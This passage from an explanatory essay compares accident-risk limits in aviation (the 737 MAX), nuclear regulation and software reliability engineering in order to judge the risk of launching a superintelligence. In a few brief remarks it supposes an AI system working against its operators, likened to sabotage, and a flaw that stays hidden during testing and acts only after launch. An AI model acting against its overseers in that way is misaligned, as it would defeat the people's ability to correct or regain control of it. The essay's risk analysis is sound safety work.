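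The FAA treats human error similarly. It doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the chance that a crew makes a mistake. If a fault is easy to recognise and the remedy doesn't overload the pilots, manufacturers may assume, when deciding how serious the fault is, that the pilots will respond correctly. A fault that would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing can then fall into a milder category, with a looser limit on its probability and no ban on single failures.

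### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, under older guidance with the same numbers. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, even if the sensor was wrong. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports the two crashes that followed. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

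Boeing counted on pilots to deal with a malfunction of MCAS. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about it.

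Boeing reviewed its work after the first crash. It had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible problem but had left it out of its analysis of failures. It hadn't used a simulator to study what would happen if one sensor stopped working and the other then gave false readings, because it had calculated that this combination was extremely improbable. Boeing concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA agreed in early 2019. If they were right, a manufacturer could follow the whole procedure and still produce an aircraft with a fatal design error.

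Every Boeing 737 MAX had the same design error, but it killed people only when a sensor gave false readings and the crew didn't react in time. Because sensors fail at random, the error resulted in a high failure rate, but most flights still landed safely. A flaw in a superintelligence, however, might show up the first time the system is used.

### Fifteen more crashes

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to recover if the controls that set the aircraft's pitch move on their own. FlightGlobal reports that the order didn't mention MCAS. On 3 December the agency finished an internal forecast for the fleet if it kept flying with the reminder but without new software. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, assuming that only one crew in a hundred would fail to respond correctly.

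Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the forecast as 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, while the committee gives the period as 30 years. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the forecast equals 36 crashes per billion flight hours from one failure condition, which is 36 times the limit. In the same fleet, a hundred failure conditions at the limit would produce 43 catastrophes, about three times the forecast. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said he knew of no other certified airliner with such a forecast, and that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

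Even so, the FAA let the fleet fly. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency after both crashes, defended that decision before Congress. Aerospace America reports that the agency had believed its order to the airlines was enough for the time being. Dickson also said that the forecast was meant to show how quickly Boeing had to repair the software, and the FAA expected the repair by July 2019.

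The decision looks less reckless when the number of aircraft and the time they would fly are taken into account. The forecast of fifteen crashes over 30 years averages one every two years, but it was for 4,800 aircraft, and only about 400 were flying. For 400 aircraft over the seven or eight months until July, it implies a 2 to 3 per cent chance of another crash. That was far above aviation's own limit, but an official might think it tolerable for a short time if the alternative was to ground the fleet. This was a state risk, and the plan was to keep it small by limiting how long it lasted.

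The forecast was probably wrong. The fleet grew to 387 aircraft between the two crashes. If all of them had been flying for the whole period, the forecast would have given a second crash in that time a probability of about 1.5 per cent. Either the FAA was very unlucky or it had trusted the pilots too much. It had assumed that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond in time, which the committee, with the test pilot's ten seconds in mind, thought far too optimistic. If the FAA had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the same calculation would have put the probability of a crash slightly above 50 per cent. An uncertain guess about human behaviour can affect a forecast more than all the careful work on sensor failure rates.

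The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing rewrote the MCAS software while the fleet was grounded, and the aircraft later returned to service.

Approving the MAX was a single decision that turned out badly, but the FAA could partly reverse it by grounding the remaining aircraft until they were safe. Investigators could use the wreckage and flight data to learn what to change. The hourly limit relies on being able to make such corrections, since being wrong about one failure condition in a hundred is tolerable when the first accident usually reveals the mistake.

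The FAA also advises manufacturers of novel systems that lack good data to build in extra margin at the start. Once the aircraft has been in service for a while, they can use what they learn to relax some of that margin, for example by checking a part less often. The builders of a first superintelligence could also build in extra margin, but if they could not recover from its first serious failure, they would have to choose the margin without any record of service.

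## Annual accident frequencies for nuclear reactors

American nuclear regulators also had little operating experience to draw on when they began to discuss numerical limits on reactor accidents in the early 1970s. Commercial reactors were too new for anyone to tell from their record how often their cores would melt. Regulators eventually set limits on yearly frequencies, some for damage to a reactor's core, some for releases of radioactive material and some for deaths.

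Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If the cooling fails, the fuel overheats and may melt (a meltdown). The core damage frequency is the estimated yearly rate of severe damage to a reactor's fuel. Most reactors stand inside a strong containment building, which should keep radioactive material in even if the core melts, so large releases are rarer than meltdowns. Whether a release kills anyone depends on the wind, how many people live nearby and how fast they leave.

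### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the goals began with the principle that living near a plant should not add significantly to a person's risk of death or illness. The commission turned this into two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

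These objectives are usually given as yearly risks of one in two million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for death from cancer. They imply that about 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year and about 1 in 500 died of cancer. Russell's asteroid comparison also starts from a background risk, but he asked for a risk comparable to or lower than the background, while the NRC asked for a thousandth of it. The commission thought 0.1 per cent was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk wouldn't necessarily be significant.

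To calculate a neighbour's risk of death, engineers have to model the weather and the evacuation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore uses two simpler figures instead, a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for a large release that begins before people nearby can evacuate. Its staff derived the second figure by working backwards from the limit on prompt deaths. A reactor that meets the first figure also meets the second if its containment fails early in no more than one core-damage accident in ten. Meeting the second figure keeps the reactor within the limit on prompt deaths if such a release gives a neighbour at most a 1 in 20 chance of dying.

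The figure for core damage partly reflects what engineers can show. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed a goal of once in 10,000 reactor-years for large-scale melting of the fuel, with a separate limit on releases. It thought engineers would struggle to show with much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than that, given earthquakes, sabotage and simultaneous failures of several systems. The committee relied on the containment to reduce the risk further.

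The commission left the core damage figure out of its 1986 policy, which refers instead to reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident will not happen at any American plant. In 1990 it called 1 in 10,000 per year a very useful benchmark. A hundred reactors running at that benchmark for 60 years would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one such accident, so the policy's wording is stricter than the benchmark, as is also the case in aviation.

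A plant that misses the goals doesn't automatically lose its licence. In 2000 the commission told its staff to state in the policy that these are goals, not limits. In 1990 it had decided that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

The goals also cover only deaths, not the loss of land or homes. Fukushima forced well over 100,000 people to leave home, though radiation killed few of them, if any. An earlier version of the goals, from 1983, excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. That exclusion would matter for superintelligence, since an AI system working against its operators would resemble sabotage more than equipment failure.

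### British and European limits

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) bases its risk levels on the danger to people rather than the condition of the reactor. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps the two levels that Koessler and colleagues cite for a member of the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. They quote these levels per plant-year, but each applies to one person's yearly risk from the whole site, however many reactors it has. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, the two levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year for the whole site.

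These levels have no legal force. The law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever the calculated number. A plant above the upper level may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce the risk. Inspectors use the lower level to decide when to stop asking for improvements. ONR (2026) proposes to rename it a "regulatory focus level" because it isn't a target for operators.

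ONR plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026 and to revise the risk levels again after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) describes the revision as part of its response to a taskforce that wanted the guidance reviewed. People who compare AI with "the nuclear limit" are therefore using a number that governments sometimes reconsider.

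Limits on accident frequency differ a good deal between countries. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. For core damage, many countries use 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for new plants and 1 in 10,000 for existing ones. The Netherlands sets a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for both. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria.

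Even within one country, core damage figures can differ because they cover different causes. France has a limit of 1 in 100,000 for new plants, which counts technical failures, human error and hazards such as earthquakes. It also has an objective of 1 in a million that excludes these hazards. Quoting only the second figure would make French policy look ten times stricter.

For large releases, Hungary and Slovenia set a limit of one in a million per reactor-year for new plants, and Finland sets one in two million. Other European regulators want the worst releases to be "practically eliminated". Under the British draft, an operator has to show either that the sequence of events is physically impossible or that the design makes it extremely unlikely, with a high degree of confidence. The operator has to support the second claim with engineering arguments as well as a low calculated frequency.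 A requirement like this would suit a one-time event such as creating superintelligence better than a yearly limit does, although the developer would still have to decide how low the probability must be.

### Where one in ten million appears

No country in the survey by Gordon and colleagues limits a reactor's total core damage frequency to Russell's figure of one in ten million per year. The strictest limit on the total is one in a million per year, though the survey doesn't cover every country with reactors.

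One in ten million a year does appear for narrower or more serious events. Swedish operators use it as an objective for releases of more than 0.1 per cent of the radioactive material in the core. India uses it as a limit on large early releases caused by faults inside the plant at full power, and Canada uses it as a limit on large releases caused by the reactor failing to shut down. Switzerland uses it to limit how much a change to a plant may increase the core damage frequency.

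The Dutch rule on group risk may be the closest match to Russell's statement in New Delhi about European plants. It limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n people outside the plant to 10⁻³/n², for any n above ten. For a hundred deaths, the limit is one in ten million per year. Britain uses the same figure for a hundred deaths, but only as the level at which inspectors can stop seeking further safety improvements. Both figures apply to accidents that kill many people, which most meltdowns so far have not done.

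The Dutch formula also requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times as rare. British policy takes less account of scale, setting a single pair of levels for every accident that kills a hundred people or more.

Russell may have been thinking of calculated results. The NRC reports that risk estimates for new designs are at least ten times lower than those for the reactors now running, but a designer's estimate is not a regulatory limit. The figure he gave in Munich, one in a million, does match the Dutch limit on core damage. Dividing a 10 per cent risk by the more common limit of 1 in 100,000 gives 10,000, rather than his million.

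### How engineers estimate a core damage frequency

Until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating the frequency of meltdowns in the usual type of commercial reactor. That year the NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study*, which put the frequency at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Such studies use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

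Suppose, with invented numbers, that storms cut a plant off from the electricity grid once in 20 years. The cooling pumps then depend on two emergency diesel generators, and one is enough. Each fails to start 1 time in 50, so both fail independently 1 time in 2,500, or 0.0004. The fault tree also needs a branch for anything that would disable both at once, such as contaminated fuel. If the chance of that is 0.001, the chance of no emergency power is about 0.0014.

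Batteries then keep some cooling going for several hours. If the crew has a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is:

0.05 per year × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007 per year

That is about one accident in 140,000 reactor-years. A full study repeats this calculation for many sequences and adds up the results. So the core damage frequency is a total for the reactor, whereas aviation's one in a billion applies to each failure condition separately.

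As in the smoke-alarm example, only the first number in the calculation is a rate. The shared cause contributes over two-thirds of the final result, but its probability is the hardest number to estimate. Engineers have recorded thousands of attempts to start diesel generators and very few cases in which one cause disabled every generator at a plant.

A bigger danger is a sequence that nobody put in the tree. For example, a flood could cut the grid connection and disable both generators. If such a flood comes once in 1,000 years and the crew can't restore power in time, it adds 0.001 per year, about 140 times the frequency just calculated. Better data on generators wouldn't reveal the omission. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee listed "inevitable incompleteness" among the reasons nobody can calculate risk precisely.

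### From one reactor to the world's fleet

The chance of at least one accident depends on how many reactors the calculation covers. The world has around 440 power reactors, or about 415 excluding those idle for years, mostly in Japan. If 440 reactors each run for 60 years, the exposure is 26,400 reactor-years.

| Frequency per reactor-year | Where it is used | One reactor, 60 years | 440 reactors, 60 years |
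|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | American benchmark for core damage | 1 in 170 | 93% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Common figure for core damage in new plants | 1 in 1,700 | 23% |
| 1 in a million | Dutch limit on core damage | 1 in 17,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in ten million | Russell's figure for a meltdown | 1 in 170,000 | 0.26% |

Using 415 reactors instead of 440 would hardly change the table. The 93 per cent figure would fall to 92, and the 23 per cent figure to 22.

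No regulator approves the 23 per cent risk in the last column, which results from several hundred separate decisions. Each regulator licenses plants in its own country, and at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, a new plant adds little to the world's total. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, the first decision to launch one would put the whole world at risk. A fair comparison might therefore use the risk from the whole fleet, though a meltdown would still be a far smaller disaster than extinction.

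The formula's assumption of independence is doubtful here too, because an earthquake can damage several reactors on one site and a design error can affect reactors on several continents. Shared causes make accidents cluster, so the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives, and the worst years have more accidents. The expected number of damaged reactors stays the same if the frequency for each is right.

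### Short periods of high risk

ONR's draft principles also cover short periods of raised risk, which are closer to a one-time event. An operator sometimes needs to accept such a risk, perhaps during an unusual repair or when workers break into an old containment to dismantle it. Averaging the risk over a long enough period makes the yearly figure look small.

Inspectors should not accept a case that relies only on such averaging or only on the short duration of the work. ONR also warns them about operators who keep extending a "temporary" risk. It expects operators to watch the plant closely throughout and to consider how they could reverse the situation or regain control if something went wrong.

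These rules weaken any argument that a one-time risk is acceptable because its average over a century falls below a yearly limit. They also show what a regulator considers when the average is not enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For a superintelligence, the hardest requirement to meet would probably be a way to regain control.

### Predictions and the record

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, cores have melted in three well-known accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down within days. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one reactor meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years.

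Core damage frequency is defined per reactor, so it is most naturally compared with the number of reactors damaged. But the three reactors at Fukushima failed because of the same tsunami, so they aren't independent evidence. When testing a prediction, it is safer to count Fukushima as one accident, for a total of three.

If the annual accident frequency were 1 in 20,000, as the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be one, and the chance of three or more would be 8 per cent. The record therefore suggests that the estimate was too low, but doesn't prove it. (The study examined American designs, and Chernobyl was a very different kind of reactor.) The American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 fits the record reasonably well, since it gives a 32 per cent chance of three or more accidents. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would be about 1 in 900.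 At Russell's one in ten million, the chance of even a single meltdown would be 1 in 500.

Analysts disagree about which accidents to count. Fuel also melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, and in 1969 at Lucens in Switzerland and Saint-Laurent in France. Adding these three brings the number of damaged reactors to eight, or one per 2,500 reactor-years. Some analysts leave them out because they were early or experimental reactors of types that utilities no longer build, and they consider such accidents poor evidence about modern plants.

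The problem with this argument is that it applies to every accident. Engineers try to fix the cause of each one, so an analyst who excludes accidents whose causes have since been fixed will end up with a rate of zero. But it would be just as odd to assume that decades of repairs had no effect. The rate has probably fallen, though nobody knows by how much.

The years since Fukushima don't settle whether reactors have become safer either. Three accidents happened in roughly the first 14,000 reactor-years and none in the 6,000 or more since. If the accident rate had stayed the same, there would still have been about a one in four chance of no accidents in that later period.

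### What the accidents changed

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held. Afterwards, utilities retrained operators and redesigned control rooms, and the NRC began work on its safety goals. The accident showed that a chain of ordinary faults and mistakes could destroy a reactor without any large pipe breaking.

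The Chernobyl accident exposed a design error in the reactor's control rods. They were meant to stop the reactor, but in certain conditions they briefly increased its power as they went in. The reactor also had no full containment building. Other reactors of the same type had run for years with the same control rod flaw because those conditions were rare, and engineers modified them after the accident. The three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last one ran until 2000.

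At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the emergency generators, an event much like the flood missing from the invented event tree. Geologists had already found traces of a similar tsunami from the year 869, so people could have anticipated the danger. Operators in many countries have since bought portable pumps and generators. Gordon and colleagues describe how risk studies used to treat each reactor separately and now increasingly include several reactors failing together, the pools that store spent fuel, and combinations of natural hazards.

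These corrections took years. Like the repair of the 737 MAX, they depended on survivors and a remaining fleet, so no such correction could follow an accident that killed everyone.

Japanese utilities now calculate core damage frequencies of roughly 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and even lower frequencies for core damage caused by some earthquakes and tsunamis. At 1 in 100,000, thirty reactors would average more than 3,000 years between meltdowns, so operating experience can't confirm such figures within anyone's lifetime, though one more accident would cast serious doubt on them.

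## Safety systems judged by failure on demand, and software faults

Engineers rate equipment that mostly stands idle, such as a nuclear plant's emergency generators, by its probability of failure on demand, a measure with no unit of time.

The main rules are in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software. It applies to safety functions, each of which does one protective job, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* describes the standard's three modes of operation. In low-demand mode a function has to act less than once a year, and in high-demand mode more than once a year. In continuous mode the demand is always there, as with a controller that keeps a boiler's flame steady.

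Each function also has a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The limits below come from Intertek (2026), a company that tests and certifies products.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
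| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

The two columns agree when demands come once a year, according to Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics*. The hourly numbers are 10,000 times smaller, and a year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000. A function that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and faces one demand a year therefore fails about once in 10,000 years, or about once in 100 million hours. Around one demand a year, the choice of measure is partly a matter of preference. The Norwegian university NTNU and research institute SINTEF note that the process industry's version of the standard allows either measure for high-demand functions and gives no guidance on choosing.

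The low-demand figure is an average because the chance of failure grows between tests. Suppose a shut-off valve gets stuck once in 100 years on average, and only a test reveals it. With yearly tests, the chance that it is stuck rises from zero just after one test to about 1 per cent just before the next, and averages 1 in 200, which is level 2. Monthly tests bring the average down to 1 in 2,400, which is level 3.

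Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers find a safety function's highest acceptable probability of failure on demand by dividing the accident frequency they can tolerate by the frequency of demands. If a chemical reaction runs out of control once in 20 years, and the company will tolerate an explosion once in 100,000 years, the function may fail on 1 demand in 5,000. Explosions are so infrequent in this example largely because demands are rare. When a demand is certain to come and comes only once, the probability of an accident equals the probability of failure on demand.

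If creating superintelligence counts as one such demand, people can compare its risk with the low-demand column without converting units. A safety function with a 10 per cent chance of failing wouldn't reach even level 1. The levels describe how good the protection is, but how much risk is tolerable depends on what happens when the protection fails.

### The protection system at Sizewell B

The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the English coast, has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong, and it had to be more reliable than level 4. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the system as a whole was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. This is the same number as Russell's figure for a meltdown, but here it is a chance per demand.

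Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the system as having two parts. The primary system ran about 100,000 lines of software, which also tested its own hardware and coped with broken components. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code contained no errors, so the primary system only had to show a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired, far simpler and able to shut the reactor down by itself. If the two failed independently and the secondary system's probability of failure on demand was 1 in 10,000, the probability of both failing would be 1 in 10 million.

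According to Hansard (1989), the record of debates and answers in the British Parliament, a minister explained that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system, its backup, only against "the less unlikely faults". Rarer faults need less protection to keep the risk equally low. For example, if both systems guard against a fault that happens once a year, and only the primary system guards against one that happens once in 10,000 years, each fault leads to an unprotected reactor about once in 10 million years.

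In a later answer, recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, another minister said that the nuclear inspectors would not let the software operate until the station's operator had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, concluded that both systems met their requirements. They also found that shared causes of failure, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that could be claimed. Each system had four channels and acted when two of them agreed. That protects against a broken circuit, but not against an error in a program copied to all four channels.

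The reactor started up in 1995. For the UK EPR, a later reactor design, the requirement was a hundred times stricter, at one failure in a billion demands. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because the methods for checking such a claim had not improved to match.

### What testing can show

Suppose a system handles n demands without failing. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the usual 95 per cent upper bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n:

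p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per demand, the level Sizewell B's primary system had to meet, takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Demonstrating 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million. Littlewood and Rushby think realistic testing can demonstrate probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The tests must resemble real demands in kind and frequency, and someone must be able to tell whether each response was right.

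When n is zero, (1 − p)ⁿ equals 1 for every p below 1, so the absence of failures rules out none of those values. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so the data alone neither set an upper bound on the risk nor give a reason to think it is high. Trials of weaker systems help only if someone can show that the launch would resemble them in the ways that matter.

When failure limits are set per hour, testing can take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it would still take about 114 years.

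Rarely used systems are easier to test because engineers can skip the time between uses. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. They warned that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added that cheap computers had made enormous simulated tests possible. The main doubt was then whether anyone could trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers.

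Finding and fixing errors doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight requirement, and the last error alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent errors tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

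They also concluded that a person with no prior opinion who sees a system run for some period without failure should give it an even chance of running as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, such a person should expect a 50 per cent chance of a failure in the next 1,000. Without strong prior grounds for confidence, a person would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of another billion.

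A good track record with earlier products gives only modest grounds for confidence in the next one. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure on the next attempt. When n is zero, the formula gives one half, which only reflects the assumption of ignorance.

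### Why several versions may fail together

Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and use the majority result. Butler and Finelli considered three versions, each of which fails on one input in a million. The system fails when at least two are wrong on the same input. If the versions fail independently and run once a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. If they don't fail independently, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

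It is doubtful that different versions of a program fail independently, because some inputs are hard for every programmer. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby still think using different versions helps, and they cite Airbus flight controls, which do this and have a very good record. But it is hard to know how much it helps in a particular system.

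A test with no joint failures can't show that two versions of a program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would then estimate a failure rate for the system that was hundreds of times too low.

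### A flaw that may be there from the start

Software doesn't wear out. An error in a program is there from the first day and produces a wrong answer whenever an input triggers it. A design error like this, present in every copy, is called a systematic fault. Hardware can have systematic faults too. If a valve's design keeps it from closing at full pressure, monthly tests at low pressure will not reveal the fault.

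IEC 61508's numerical targets apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard recommends stricter working methods at higher levels, much as aviation does. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of the standard still didn't agree on what following those methods shows about a finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4 but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

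The risk from a systematic fault needs two numbers. Let q be the probability that a fatal flaw is present, and r the rate at which the flaw causes a disaster if it is. With probability 1 − q nothing ever happens. Otherwise the formula for a constant rate applies, so the risk by time T is:

P = q × (1 − exp(−r × T))

At first this is close to q × r × T, so the system seems to have an ordinary failure rate of q × r. Later the exponential shrinks towards zero and the risk levels off at q. The next table compares three systems that all start with a rate of one in a million per hour.

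| Chance of a flaw (q) | Disasters per hour if flawed (r) | Risk in 1 hour | In 1,000 hours | In 100,000 hours | In 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The hourly rate alone makes these systems look identical, although their long-run risks differ by a factor of a thousand. Averaging over a lifetime can be even more misleading. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would cause a disaster within the first hour. Averaged over a planned life of a million hours, that is one disaster per 10 million hours. The average is correct, but all the risk comes in the first hour.

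In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) cite the Ariane 5 rocket as a real case of a flaw with immediate effect. Its guidance system had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail, and a single realistic test would have revealed it. They recommend realistic testing even for software that its makers have good reason to think perfect, since it can at least rule out the worst case.

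Their version of the formula counts demands instead of hours, and the chance of ever having a failure still can't exceed the chance that a flaw exists. This limit matters most for systems with many demands. They imagine a reactor protection system that faces two demands a year for 30 years. If it fails on 1 demand in 1,000, it has a 94 per cent chance of handling all 60 without a failure. In their airliner example, a fleet of 400 aircraft makes 3.6 million flights, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of failure per flight gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one failure. Showing that the design has at most a 10 per cent chance of containing such a flaw would give better assurance, however many flights the fleet makes.

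Operating without a disaster lowers q, the chance of a flaw, but only slowly if the flaw would rarely cause one. In the second row of the table, q falls from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent after 1,000 hours without a disaster, and to 3.9 per cent after 100,000 hours. If a flaw in a superintelligence could take effect only after launch, its r would be zero during testing, so a clean test record would not change q.

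People usually don't know r. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) deal with this by finding the value that gives the worst prediction. That value lies between the extremes, because a flaw that often causes failures would soon have been noticed, and one that almost never causes them does little harm. Suppose a safety system in a car model starts with a 50 per cent chance of being free of faults, and the cars then go a year without a failure. Even with the worst r, the chance of another year without a failure is above 80 per cent. Over longer periods, the guaranteed chance of no failures falls towards 50 per cent, because the first year is weaker evidence about the more distant future.

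### Claiming that a system is probably perfect

Littlewood and Rushby used the same idea to save the argument for having a backup. They consider two channels, either of which can make the system safe. Channel A is complex, so engineers accept that it sometimes fails and estimate how often. Channel B is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never have a critical failure from a design error. For B, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect rather than how often it fails.

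The whole system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and doesn't depend on which demand arrives. So if both probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect doesn't change the chance that A will fail on this demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because a demand that makes one channel fail is probably hard for the other too.

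In practice nobody knows either probability exactly, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may wonder whether the designers misunderstood what the system was for, which would also count against B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, C, and assume that if the shared error exists, the system fails. With values they consider plausible and cautious, the result is:

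C + (A fails × B imperfect) = 0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00002

That is 1 in 50,000, which meets level 4 but is 200 times the limit for Sizewell B's protection system. Better channels would not bring it down to that limit. If both probabilities were 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000 because of C. British assessors often refuse to accept claims of a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any one system, because they think some doubt about the basics always remains.

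Littlewood and Povyakalo's follow-up, *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (2013), handles doubt differently. Littlewood and Rushby sum up its rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that A fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, she can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million. For a single decision, the other 15 per cent matters far more than the one in 100 million, because she has no bound on the chance of failure in those cases. In the worst case, the overall chance of failure is about 15 per cent.

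### Where the argument is weak

Even a correct mathematical proof covers only a description of a system and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993. Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident that shows why this matters. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them had run dry, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft relied on whichever seemed healthier, but that one couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. The mistake was in the rules for judging a computer's health, so a program that followed those rules perfectly would have made the same mistake.

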